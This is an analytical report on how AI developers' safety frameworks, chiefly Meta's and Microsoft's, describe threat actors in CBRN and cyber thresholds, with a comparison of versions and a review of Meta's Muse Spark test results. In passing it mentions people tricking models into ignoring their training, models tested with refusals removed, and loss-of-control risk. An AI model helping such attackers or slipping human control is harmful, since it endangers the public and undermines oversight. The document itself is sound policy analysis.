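# How Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and other AI developers describe threat actors in their safety frameworks

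## What an actor phrase does in a safety framework

A safety framework is a policy for how an AI developer will look for, test for and limit the most severe risks from its most capable models. The usual worry is misuse, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, OpenAI released a trial version of its own later that year, and at least a dozen developers now have one.

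Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are described levels of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards, hold back release or stop. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls this an "if-then" structure. If a model has a certain capability, then certain protections must be in place before the developer proceeds.

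The "if" half is seldom about the model alone. Somebody has to build the weapon, so the developer imagines a person, group or state using the model (the threat actor) and describes them. That description, such as "low-skilled actor" or "non-subject matter expert", is the actor phrase. The choice of actor matters because the same model may reach the threshold for one actor and fall well short of it for another.

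### The Seoul commitments

Most of these documents exist because of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to them. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), two from South Korea (Samsung Electronics and Naver), two from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute), and one each from Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI) and China (Zhipu.ai). The news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, days before the summit in France.

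*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) does not require companies to describe who might misuse their models. Signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, to explain how they chose them, and to give "specific examples of situations" in which a model would pose such a risk. Those situations will often involve a person, but they don't have to. The copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, uses the word "actors" several times, always for people with a legitimate interest in the developer's work, such as home governments ("trusted actors") and academics ("external actors"). The only mention of anything close to an adversary is in a pledge to invest in safeguards against insider threats.

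A developer could therefore keep its promise with thresholds that mention no actors, and xAI, which relies on test results, has nearly done so. However, one line in the closing definitions is relevant to wording: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." That is hard if readers cannot tell which actors a threshold refers to.

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published safety frameworks by March 2025, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six had published nothing by December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

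The frameworks at issue here, in their current versions, are these:

- Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2, which Meta announced on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). It replaces the Frontier AI Framework.
- Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), from February 2026. The first version came out a year earlier.
- Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, the original version from early 2025.
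- xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective 30 June 2026.
- The frameworks of NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic, all out by March 2025.

Three other developers' frameworks serve as comparisons. METR lists version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as the latest; version 3.3 dates from May 2026. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, according to an update to a post by Google DeepMind (2025). OpenAI still treats its Preparedness Framework as the foundation, but has added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote with particular legal obligations in mind.

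New law prompted much of this rewriting. Microsoft attributes its 2026 revision to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, New York's RAISE Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in its change log. The California act requires large developers to publish a framework but lets them decide what standards to include. The EU code, however, calls for "measurable" risk tiers, in a passage quoted in METR's December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

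### A threshold sentence in pieces

Amazon's threshold for CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) is a useful example because it contains most of the usual parts in a single sentence.

| Slot | Amazon's words |
|---|---|
| Actor: skill | "non-subject matter expert" |
| Actor: resources | nothing |
| Actor: number | "a", so presumably one person |
| Act | "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon" |
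| Strength of help | "material uplift" |
| Baseline | "beyond other publicly available research or tools" |

The sentence also specifies the kind of help, "expert-level, interactive instruction", which many thresholds leave open.

An actor's resources and time matter as well as skill, because a non-expert with a rented laboratory and a year to spare poses a very different threat from a non-expert with a kitchen. Other developers have specified resources and time. Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force in early 2025, testers were to assume an attacker with funding and up to a year to invest. Meta has specified the number of actors, with the phrase "small cells".

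Uplift means how much better someone performs a harmful task with the model than without it. In principle, testers can measure it with an uplift study, which Amazon describes in a footnote as a controlled trial in which one group attempts the task with the model and another attempts it without. The difference between the groups' performance is the uplift, but the trial can't determine how large that difference must be to count as "material". The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared its six members' thresholds for biological weapons and found that all of them qualify the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". It acknowledges that developers must use their own judgment about what those words require, and they must do so however exactly a framework describes the actor.

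The baseline is whatever tools and information the actor already has. It is closely tied to the actor phrase, because "a beginner with a search engine" and "a beginner with last year's best chatbot" count as different actors in a trial.

### Changing only the actor

The threshold and figures in the example below are invented. The threshold is: *the model provides meaningful uplift, beyond a search engine, that enables [actor] to produce a known toxin*. Here, "meaningful" means that the chance of success rises by at least 20 percentage points.

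| Actor | Search engine only | With a weaker model | With a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scientific training | 0% | 2% | 25% |
| Undergraduate science degree | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| Specialist with a doctorate | 85% | 87% | 90% |

If the brackets contain "a science graduate", the weaker model already reaches the threshold. If they contain "a person with no scientific training", only the stronger model reaches it, because that person cannot follow the weaker model's advice. If they contain "a specialist", no model can reach it, because the specialist starts at 85% and can gain at most 15 points, while the threshold requires 20.

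A threshold is most cautious when it names an actor of moderate skill, who knows enough to use the model's help but still needs it. Naming a less skilled actor therefore doesn't always make the threshold more cautious.

The skill level at which a model helps most can depend on the act. If the act is making a novel toxin rather than a known one, a specialist may start with almost no chance of success and so have plenty of room to improve, while a beginner fails with either of the models being compared. This is presumably why Microsoft, for one, pairs experts with novel threats and less skilled people with known ones at the levels that call for extra safeguards. The measured benefit also depends on what the tester counts. A specialist who would have succeeded anyway might succeed in a month instead of a year, and a trial that records only success or failure would miss that.

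Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. In the policies that the Frontier Model Forum surveyed in mid-2025, Anthropic compared new models with what was available in 2023, while Amazon, Meta and Microsoft compared them with whatever was available at the time. (OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons used the tools of 2021.) Suppose a less careful company makes the weaker model in the table freely available. With a moving baseline, the science graduate now starts at 30%, so a new model that takes the graduate to 45% adds only 15 points and stays under the threshold. If that model becomes freely available too, the next one can go to 60%, and the one after that to 75%, without any of the three counting as meaningful uplift. Against the fixed baseline of 5%, the first of them would have added 40 points. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It also worries that a developer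 with a fixed baseline could fall behind competitors who take fewer precautions.

### Three questions about precision

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. One of the paper's criticisms was that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word. Actor phrases are only one place where a framework can be vague, but vagueness in them can be defined fairly precisely.

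An actor phrase is precise to the extent that independent readers would agree on who fits it. Readers can judge this by asking who clearly fits, who clearly does not, and whether a tester could recruit someone who fits.

The first two are hard to apply to real wording. The Frontier Model Forum reported a consensus among its members on "non-expert uplift" and described their thresholds as slight variations on one idea. But its brief refers to the people concerned as having "limited scientific expertise", as "non-expert" and as "low-skill", and these are not obviously the same people. A physics professor is not an expert in pathogens but is hardly low-skill. OpenAI's "novice", in the threshold the brief reproduces, is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Read literally, that definition excludes someone with no technical background, who is surely a non-expert.

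The third question is whether a tester can recruit people who fit the phrase. Nobody will enroll would-be terrorists in a trial, so the tester looks for harmless people with the same education, money and time, and a phrase like "malicious actor" doesn't specify any of these. Some phrases pass the first two questions and fail this one. Readers might largely agree on which countries have a "moderately resourced" weapons program, but no tester can enroll a country. Even when a phrase passes all three, readers can disagree about what a result means. If three of forty biology graduates succeed, one reader will say that is enough to show the model can "enable a biology graduate", and another will want to know how the typical graduate did.

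Tests without volunteers also depend on the actor phrase. To find out the most a model can do, Microsoft's evaluators may retrain it or connect it to tools, and the company wants them to scale that effort to the resources of the actors in the relevant threat model. Evaluators therefore need to know whether the actor is, for example, a student or a government to decide when to stop.

The precision of an actor phrase is different from its breadth, which is how many kinds of actor the threshold covers, and its strictness, which is how early a model reaches the threshold. "A ten-year-old child working alone" is very precise, but it is also very narrow, and it is lax because a model would have to do almost all the work itself to reach the threshold. "Any capable adversary" is broad and probably strict, but it is imprecise enough that readers could disagree about what it means. If help to any one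 of the covered actors is enough, broadening the phrase to include another kind of actor can make the threshold stricter but never laxer. Precision has no such link to breadth or strictness, so more precise wording can make a threshold stricter or laxer, depending on whom it describes.

### Misusers and attackers

All of the actors so far want the model's help. Frameworks also describe people who attack the model itself by stealing its weights or defeating its safeguards. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter it. Amazon has "Safety Measures" to stop users from drawing out a dangerous ability and separate "Security Measures" to prevent unauthorized access to the weights or the guardrails.

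One person can fill both roles, as when somebody tricks a model into ignoring its training and then asks it about nerve agents, but often the roles belong to different people. An intelligence service that steals a model, for example, may already have all the chemists it needs. A single document may therefore describe the two roles differently. Microsoft's CBRN thresholds refer to people with a STEM education or a doctorate, whereas its security measures for high-risk models are meant to keep out "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". xAI names state-sponsored actors and insiders among those its security has to withstand. Readers can learn from these security descriptions how well the developer means to guard the model, but not how capable the model has to be before its users become a concern.

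## Meta: actors attached to outcomes and threat scenarios

Meta first lists outcomes it wants to prevent, such as the spread of chemical weapons to people who could not previously make them, and then considers how a model might help cause each one. The Frontier Model Forum calls thresholds set this way "outcome-based". Meta describes actors both in the outcomes and in the threat scenarios that lead to them, and the two descriptions don't always match.

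### From outcome to risk level

Version 2 of Meta's framework, from April 2026, has five steps. The example here is CB 1, the first outcome on its chemical and biological list.

1. Meta names a catastrophic outcome. CB 1 is the proliferation of known, medium-impact weapons "for low and moderate skill actors".
2. It works out threat scenarios, which are routes that may be enough to produce the outcome. In one of them, small cells of these actors gain the scientific ability to get through complex chemical or biological work.
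3. For each scenario it lists enabling capabilities, meaning things the model would have to be able to do. For CB 1 they include doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant sub-specialty and the ability to explain technical material to non-experts.
4. It tests for those capabilities. The first tests are meant to rule risk out. If the model does well on them, Meta moves on to more realistic ones, which may include uplift studies or having experts try to misuse the model.
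5. It assigns a risk level, before counting any safeguards. A model is "high" if deploying it could substantially contribute to any one scenario, and "moderate or lower" if not. The top level, "critical", is for a model that could contribute even during development, or that could "uniquely enable" a scenario in a way Meta cannot mitigate.

Meta may still release a model it has rated high risk if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to moderate. It publishes only outlines of its threat scenarios and withholds the detailed steps, partly for security. Outsiders must therefore rely mostly on the phrases describing actors to work out whom a threshold concerns.

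### The chemical and biological rows

| Outcome | Weapon | Actor in the outcome | Actor in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB 1 | Known, medium-impact, biological or chemical | "low and moderate skill actors" | "small cells" of the same actors |
| CB 2 | High-impact, equivalent to known agents, biological or chemical | "high-skilled actors" | "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" |
| CB 3 | High-impact, biological, with novel capabilities | "high-skilled actors" | "a group with extensive resources" |

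In CB 1's second scenario, small cells learn to do more damage with attacks that would otherwise have little impact. Under CB 2, the group either obtains a high-impact agent and scales up production, or upgrades a weaker agent until its impact is as high. Under CB 3, the group can "meaningfully accelerate" work on a novel biological agent.

The scenarios for CB 1 and CB 2 describe the actor more narrowly than the outcomes do, by specifying a group and, for CB 2, money. For CB 3, skill appears in the outcome, but the scenario includes only resources. A rich organization with mediocre scientists would therefore fit the scenario but not the outcome. Meta may intend both conditions to apply, or it may assume that anyone with enough money can hire skilled people. It is also unclear whether "extensive resources" are greater than those of a "well-resourced" group.

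Some actors fit no row. A microbiologist with a doctorate who works alone on a medium-impact pathogen is too skilled for CB 1, but CB 2 requires a group, money and a high-impact weapon. A small cell of amateurs with a high-impact weapon is also missing, but this gap looks harmless, since a model that could get them that far would presumably have helped them with something easier first. No row mentions a government either, although Meta writes in its introduction that it considered "both state and non-state actors".

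### Skill levels without definitions

Meta's terminology appendix defines fourteen terms, including "Frontier AI" and "uplift studies", but it does not define low, moderate or high skill, "small cells", "well-resourced" or "medium-impact". The introduction refers only to "high- and low-skill actors", so moderate-skill actors first appear in the table.

The enabling capabilities might fill the gap indirectly. If a model has to supply graduate-level knowledge of biology, biochemistry and chemistry before small cells can succeed, the cells presumably lack that knowledge. On this reading, a CB 1 actor is someone without graduate-level knowledge of these subjects. This works at the extremes, since it includes someone who left school at eighteen and excludes a practising virologist.

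The same reasoning works badly for CB 2. There the model has to supply "PhD level knowledge" in the sub-specialties for particular agents, which implies that Meta's high-skilled actors lack that knowledge. They could still be highly skilled, since a plant geneticist with a doctorate may know very little about growing a particular virus. But the CB 1 actors lack this specialist knowledge too. The two groups must therefore differ in what they already know, which we can't infer from a list of what the model provides.

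There are also two reasons to distrust the inference. Meta labels the capabilities as examples, so a missing item is not evidence of anything. A model may also need knowledge that its user already has. A good chemistry tutor, for example, knows everything the student knows, so the student's ignorance can't be inferred from the tutor's qualifications.

The line between low and moderate skill matters little, because help to either kind of actor is enough for CB 1 and the moderately skilled will usually benefit first. The important line is between moderate and high skill, which a tester recruiting volunteers for a CB 1 trial would quickly have to draw. The framework does not settle whether a final-year chemistry student, or a laboratory technician with ten years' experience and no degree, counts as moderately or highly skilled.

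### Cyber: a price in place of a person

Meta does not specify an attacker in its three cyber outcomes or their threat scenarios, apart from a passing mention of "scam centers" among the example capabilities for fraud. Cyber 1 covers break-ins that cause mass casualties or major financial loss, Cyber 2 covers the automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software, and Cyber 3 covers large-scale fraud, extortion and scams. In every scenario, the attack has to take significantly less money or time than it would otherwise. For Cyber 2, the flaws must also be ones that expert teams would need, on average, a month or more to find.

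Stating the price of an attack can partly replace a description of the attacker. If, for example, a new model cut the cost of a certain kind of break-in from $500,000 to $5,000, Meta wouldn't need to describe the new attackers, because they would be anyone with $5,000 and a motive.

Defining a threat by its outcome without specifying an actor works best if the model does everything, because then the user's skill hardly matters. Meta (2025) required "complete end to end automation" for Cyber 1 in version 1.1 of the framework. In version 2, the AI system only has to contribute substantially to the break-in. Somebody else does the rest, so their skill matters again, but Meta removed the automation requirement without specifying who that actor is.

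Meta's tests still mostly treat the model as working alone. They begin with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. If it succeeds less than 75% of the time in every category, even with ten attempts at each exercise, Meta rates it moderate or lower and stops testing. Otherwise, the model moves on to harder tests, such as taking over a simulated corporate network without setting off alarms. Another of the harder tests measures whether the model can automate any single step that currently holds attackers back. That test would better suit a model that performs poorly alone but is very useful to a moderately skilled hacker. However, such a model could score too low on the exercises to reach it.

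Meta also changed what it compares the price with. Version 1.1 used the "cost of services on black market". Researchers can look that up, at least roughly, but it falls as criminals adopt AI. Version 2 uses what would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities", a baseline that criminals' use of AI doesn't affect. But nobody can observe prices in a world without frontier AI, and they will become harder to estimate the longer frontier AI is in use.

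### "Net new"

Meta lists an outcome only if it meets four criteria. The outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", by which Meta means that people cannot currently bring it about "as described" without general-purpose AI. The description can include the scale, the cost or the threat actor.

CB 1 and CB 2 involve known weapons or their equivalents, so somebody has probably made something like them already. If these outcomes are net new, it is largely because a different sort of person would be making the weapons. Meta therefore needs a fairly clear idea of who its low-, moderate- and high-skilled actors are before it can decide whether these outcomes belong on the list, and readers need the same information to check its decision.

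It is unclear which actors CB 2 covers. A state weapons program is surely a well-resourced group of highly skilled people, and some states made high-impact agents long before AI could help. If CB 2 covers states, it is hard to see how it is net new, so Meta presumably has weaker groups in mind. But some weaker groups have also made chemical weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained chemists, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Meta could reply that "high-impact" means something much worse than that attack, but it doesn't define the term. CB 3 avoids the problem because the weapon is new, so a state could count as the actor.

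The criterion may also explain why Meta's framework leaves out the lone microbiologist. If such a person can already make a medium-impact weapon without help, the outcome isn't new.

In version 1.1, Meta compared outcomes with what was possible using "existing tools and resources", which by then included other companies' chatbots. An outcome could therefore have dropped off the list because a competitor's model had made it possible. Version 2 prevents this by excluding general-purpose AI from the comparison. But Meta's definition of an uplift study still gives the control group "existing AI models". The results of these studies may determine whether a model is judged to contribute to a listed outcome, and their baseline still shifts as new models are released, which allows risk creep.

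### What changed between the versions

| Passage | Version 1.1, February 2025 | Version 2, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of threat scenarios | How "different threat actors" might achieve an outcome | Events that may be sufficient for an outcome, including threat actors "(as relevant)" |
| Definition of threat modeling | How "different threat actors" could use frontier AI to produce outcomes | How frontier AI "could contribute" to outcomes |
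| CB 1, first scenario | Cells gain "scientific and operational" capabilities for chemical and biological work | Cells gain "scientific" capabilities for chemical or biological work |
| CB 1, second scenario | Cells consistently carry out complex biological laboratory protocols | Cells increase the impact of otherwise low-impact attacks |
| CB 2, weapons | Biological | Biological or chemical |
| CB 2, second scenario | The group improves a medium-impact biological agent | The group upgrades a "lower-impact agent" |
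| Tools the tester adds to the model | Those "a particular threat actor might seek to leverage" | Those "that could be leveraged" |
| Barriers such as laboratory access | "a threat actor's ability" to overcome them | "the ability" to overcome them |

The outcome and scenario for CB 3 stayed the same, as did the skill levels throughout.

The new definitions may have an innocent explanation. In version 2, Meta added loss of control, in which people lose the ability to direct or shut down an AI system. This can happen without anyone misusing the system, so a definition that required a threat actor would no longer fit every scenario.

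That explanation is less convincing for the last two rows of the table, which come from the section on evaluation. Under the 2025 wording, a tester deciding which extra tools to give the model had to consider a particular actor, who might be a student with free software or a government laboratory with its own. Under the 2026 wording, the tester can include any tool that exists. This may well be more cautious, since the model is not judged safer because its user has few resources. The sentence about barriers is harder to defend. It concerns access to computing power, restricted materials and laboratories, and the ability to overcome such barriers depends on the actor. A state has laboratories that a small cell may lack.

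The tests still refer to actors in some places. A new section on chemical and biological risks ties each outcome to "a given class of threat actors and attack types", and Meta now describes the adversaries it expects to attack its safeguards. For drones and other physical machinery, a risk it is still studying, Meta suggests testing only with publicly available software, because it assumes that anyone with much better private software could probably build a specialized model anyway.

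Most of the edits to the CB 1 scenarios make the threshold stricter, because a model can now reach it by helping with chemistry alone, without supplying operational skill. But the old second scenario was probably the easiest in the table to test. A laboratory could recruit amateurs, give them a harmless protocol of similar difficulty and count how many completed it consistently. No laboratory can ask volunteers to make an attack worse, as the new scenario would require, so testers have to rely on written questions and expert opinion.

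Meta's change log lists the new name, the new threshold language, loss of control, governance, reporting and a revised definition of frontier AI. It omits the definition of a threat scenario, the CB 1 scenarios, the chemical weapons in CB 2, the black-market comparison, the "net new" criterion and the edits to the evaluation section. The log covers only "key changes", so Meta never presented it as complete. Still, Meta promises elsewhere in the document to record a justification for updates in the log, and anyone relying on the log would think the chemical and biological rows had not changed.

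### "Uniquely enable" and "substantially contribute"

One change recorded in the log matters a great deal for actors. Under version 1.1, a model was critical if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which Meta took to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

This test fails if two companies release models that are equally good at guiding a small cell through making a toxin. The cell could use either, so neither model is unique and neither counts as critical. The level below, "high", covered models that gave significant uplift but did not enable any scenario. On a literal reading, a model that enabled a scenario, but only as well as a rival did, fit neither level, though Meta would presumably have called it high.

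Meta made the same error in 2025. It described each scenario as an essential part of the path to a catastrophe, and argued that if a model doesn't uniquely enable that part, the part "is still a barrier". That doesn't follow, because another model may already have removed the barrier. Version 2 no longer contains the argument.

The old wording has some merit. Withholding a model achieves little if the same help is easily available elsewhere, so a company that gives away model weights has good reason to ask what difference its own release would make. But if every company reasons this way about the others, none of them will withhold anything. The alternatives may also disappear, because a company can patch or withdraw a chatbot that it runs on its own computers, while it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

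The word "uniquely" had its greatest effect on the most capable actors. A well-resourced group of experts has other options, such as rival models, hired specialists and more time, so hardly anything it does "would not occur" without one particular model. CB 2 and CB 3 could therefore almost never have made a model critical. In version 2, a model substantially contributes if it is "a material factor" in an outcome, so help to people who would have managed eventually can qualify. This is especially important for CB 3, which is about speeding up work that the group can already do. The change of verb probably did more to bring expert actors within reach of the thresholds than any edit to their descriptions, although Meta doesn't explain how large a factor must be to count as material.

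Meta relaxed the consequences at the same time. The critical level went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The second change is smaller than the wording suggests, because Meta already planned in 2025 to use safeguards to bring high-risk models down to moderate risk. "Uniquely enable" also remains one of the two ways a model can reach the critical level.

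### The skill levels in Meta's 2026 reports

When Meta releases a frontier model, it now publishes a preparedness report with its test results and its reasons for the release. The first was the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from 28 April 2026. In the section restating the chemical and biological outcomes, Meta widened CB 1 slightly, from medium-impact weapons to "low/medium-impact" ones, and again did not define the skill levels.

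Meta's chemical and biological tests hardly distinguish between amateurs and experts. Meta sorted the tests into nine groups and assigned eight to both CB 1 and CB 2, so it uses the same score as evidence about both kinds of actor. The ninth group, computational biology tasks with specialist software, covers CB 2 and CB 3.

The most direct evidence came from 44 tasks based on bottlenecks, the points where real attackers would otherwise tend to fail. Meta tested a version of Muse Spark without its usual refusals. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, and another AI model applied it. Meta called an average score of at least 50% "possibly enabling" and one of at least 70% "likely enabling". Muse Spark averaged at least 50% on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 operational tasks, such as planning an attack and avoiding detection.

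These scores don't show who the answers would enable. An answer that scores 60% may be enough for a trained chemist, who can fill in the rest, while an amateur may get stuck at the first gap. A trial with volunteers at each skill level could measure this difference, but these tests did not include one. Meta also acknowledged that its experts disagreed about which scores would make a difference in the real world. It had planned to count certain mistakes as critical failures, but left them out of the results because the experts couldn't agree on which mistakes those were. Those mistakes might have been the best indication of whether an amateur could use an answer.

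Meta rated Muse Spark high risk before safeguards because it could not rule out a substantial contribution to "one or more" of the scenarios. It did not specify which, and its rule did not require it to, since any one scenario is enough. The rating therefore didn't depend on where the boundaries between the skill levels lie.

The actor categories had more influence on what Meta postponed. Muse Spark was available only inside Meta's own products, and Meta judged CB 1 and CB 2 to be the most relevant outcomes for that setting. It thought the model might pose similar risks under CB 3, but postponed a full assessment until a future deployment called for one. Meta did the same in its June *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a version that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents.

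According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), outside developers could connect the model to their own software and tools from July. Meta noted that its computational biology tasks were most relevant to "higher-skilled actors" and particularly important for this kind of access. The average score on the specialist-software tasks rose from 39.2 to 55.2 out of 100, yet Meta kept the high rating under CB 1 and CB 2 and gave no separate verdict on CB 3. A CB 3 verdict would not have changed the overall rating, but it could still affect the choice of safeguards, because a beginner is likely to ask for a recipe, which a model can learn to refuse, while an expert team may ask a long series of narrow questions that look like ordinary research.

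The July report still cites version 2 of the framework. Meta has newer models, including Muse Wonder, which Pogorelec (2026) covers in an October article, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*.

Meta changed its cyber rating between April and July without having to consider any actor. The original Muse Spark completed none of ten attacks on networks of several machines, and Meta rated it moderate or lower. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 97% of a standard set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises with ten attempts at each, well above the 75% threshold. It was much weaker on harder tests. Given known flaws in real software, it produced a working exploit in only 5 of 869 tasks within two hours. Meta decided that it could not rule out high risk and adopted that rating as a precaution. An expert using Muse Spark 1.1 might get much further than the model did alone, but Meta's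 cyber scenarios do not require testing for this.

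## Microsoft and Amazon: skill levels tied to education

Microsoft and Amazon both describe some threat actors by their level of education. This makes their skill levels clearer than Meta's, which don't specify where moderate skill ends and high skill begins. But neither company gives an education level for every actor, and the two set the most important threshold differently.

### Microsoft's four levels

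Microsoft rates each model low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous ability it tracks. It can release a model rated low or medium under its ordinary rules for responsible AI. A model rated high or critical needs further review, along with enough safeguards to bring it down to medium. These are the thresholds from February 2026 for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks:

| Level | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks |
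|---|---|---|
| Low | No actor. The model doesn't answer, or gives only public information | No actor. The model gives public information but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack |
| Medium | "Some assistance" to an expert ("PhD level education in related fields") in developing a known threat | Helps a "low-skilled actor" with low-level phishing, spoofing or social engineering, by automating parts of the planning |
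| High | Meaningful uplift to an expert in developing and delivering a novel threat, or to a "medium-skilled actor" ("e.g., STEM education") in developing and delivering a known one | Meaningful uplift to a "low-to-medium skilled actor" in creating and conducting highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Critical | Meaningful uplift to an expert in developing a "highly dangerous novel threat", or significantly lower barriers for a "low-skilled actor" developing and delivering a known one | Meaningful uplift to a "low-skilled actor" in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enables "a well-resourced and expert actor" to use novel strategies against hardened targets |

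An expert's field has to be related to the weapon, so a nuclear physicist counts as an expert on radiological devices but not on viruses, which seems right.

The medium-skilled actor is less clearly defined. "STEM education" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) is only an example, and it specifies neither a subject nor a level. It fits both a biochemist with a master's degree and a software engineer who stopped studying biology at sixteen. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises biochemists' chance of making a known toxin from 10% to 45%, and software engineers' from 0% to 5%. Trials would measure an uplift of 35 percentage points for biochemists and 5 for software engineers, even though every volunteer in both trials would fit Microsoft's description.

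Microsoft does not define the low-skilled actor. By elimination, the term presumably means someone without a STEM education. That would put a laboratory technician who learned on the job in the same class as someone with no laboratory experience.

### Known and novel threats

Microsoft combines the actor's skill with the kind of weapon. Known threats copy weapons that already exist, while novel threats are new. Rearranged by actor, the CBRN levels look like this:

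| Actor | Known threat | Novel threat |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Medium | High, or critical if "highly dangerous" |
| Medium-skilled | High | Not listed |
| Low-skilled | Critical | Not listed |

For known threats, the rating rises as the actor's skill falls, because the model has to supply whatever the actor lacks. An expert can often work from published research, so a little help from a model doesn't change much. A model that can guide a beginner to a working weapon provides most of the expertise needed, and far more people could use it.

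The two empty cells probably don't matter. A model that could guide a STEM graduate in making a novel weapon could almost certainly help an expert make one too, so Microsoft would still rate it at least "high".

The combination of an expert and a known threat is more troubling. The medium level covers "some assistance", but no higher level covers a great deal of assistance. For example, a microbiologist with a doctorate could be able to recreate a known and very deadly virus in five years without a model, or in six months with one. If she works alone, she fits none of the outcomes in Meta's framework. Microsoft's framework covers her, but at a level where the company may release the model without further review. Microsoft could reply that she would have succeeded anyway. That is a good reply for the easier weapons, but not for the hardest, which require far more than a doctorate in a related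 field. Meta at least separates known weapons by their impact, whereas Microsoft considers how dangerous a threat is only if it is novel.

The verbs also vary, and at the medium level the expert only has to "develop" the weapon. The table therefore doesn't cover a model that helps an expert deliver a known weapon they can already make. Delivery can be the harder part. Aum Shinrikyo's members released their sarin by puncturing plastic bags with umbrellas, and a better method would probably have killed many more people.

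### Hackers without a diploma

Microsoft doesn't define skill levels by education in the cyber column. This is reasonable, since many capable hackers taught themselves, but Microsoft gives no other way to distinguish the levels, such as a task that a medium-skilled hacker can do and a low-skilled one can't.

The omission makes the top two levels harder to tell apart. The "low-to-medium skilled" actor at high seems to include the "low-skilled" actor at critical. If so, only the task distinguishes the two levels. Microsoft's examples of the task at high include finding new chains of zero-day exploits, which use several flaws in a row that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. At critical, the task is to identify and exploit "major vulnerabilities". A beginner who uses a model to find a zero-day chain and shut down a hospital's computers has done both tasks.

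The critical task may even be the easier one. A major vulnerability could be a well-known flaw that the victim has not fixed, and exploiting such a flaw is much easier than discovering a new chain. On a literal reading, a model could therefore reach critical by helping a beginner with something simpler than the examples listed at high.

Microsoft may mean "low-to-medium" as a separate band just above low. The levels would then follow the same logic as those for known CBRN threats, but a tester would need to know where the low band ends and the next begins. Under either reading, Microsoft requires safeguards before releasing a model rated high or critical. But the reading affects how strongly Microsoft protects the model from theft, because the strictest security applies only at critical.

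The other actor at the critical level is "well-resourced and expert". This is the only mention of resources in either set of thresholds, and Microsoft doesn't say how much money it means.

### What Microsoft changed in 2026

The CBRN and cyber thresholds that Microsoft published in February 2025 describe threat actors in exactly the same words.

The new material is in the text around them. Microsoft now says it builds a risk model for each dangerous ability, with advice from outside experts. It uses these models to decide which scenarios and threat actors to prioritize, and to identify where an attacker would get stuck and how likely and severe the result would be. Evaluators then plan their tests around the chosen scenarios. The actors who matter most in practice are therefore described in risk models that the framework does not include. Those models may well define "low-skilled" properly.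 Microsoft has good reason not to publish where attackers get stuck, but explaining what counts as a STEM education seems unlikely to help a terrorist.

The 2026 version also makes two smaller changes. It requires evaluators to record the assumptions behind each evaluation, which could include who the user is. But it softens the wording on factors outside the model, which include what people could already do with existing tools. In the 2025 version these factors "then inform" the model's rating, while in 2026 they "may also inform" it, so the comparison with existing tools now sounds optional. A tester can't work out uplift for any actor without some kind of comparison.

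Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds by saying they offer "important flexibility" while the science of evaluation is young. That is a fair reason not to set a number for "meaningful uplift", since nobody yet knows how to choose one, but it is a weaker reason to leave the actor undefined. Microsoft could commit to testing with, say, second-year biology students and still use its judgment about the result.

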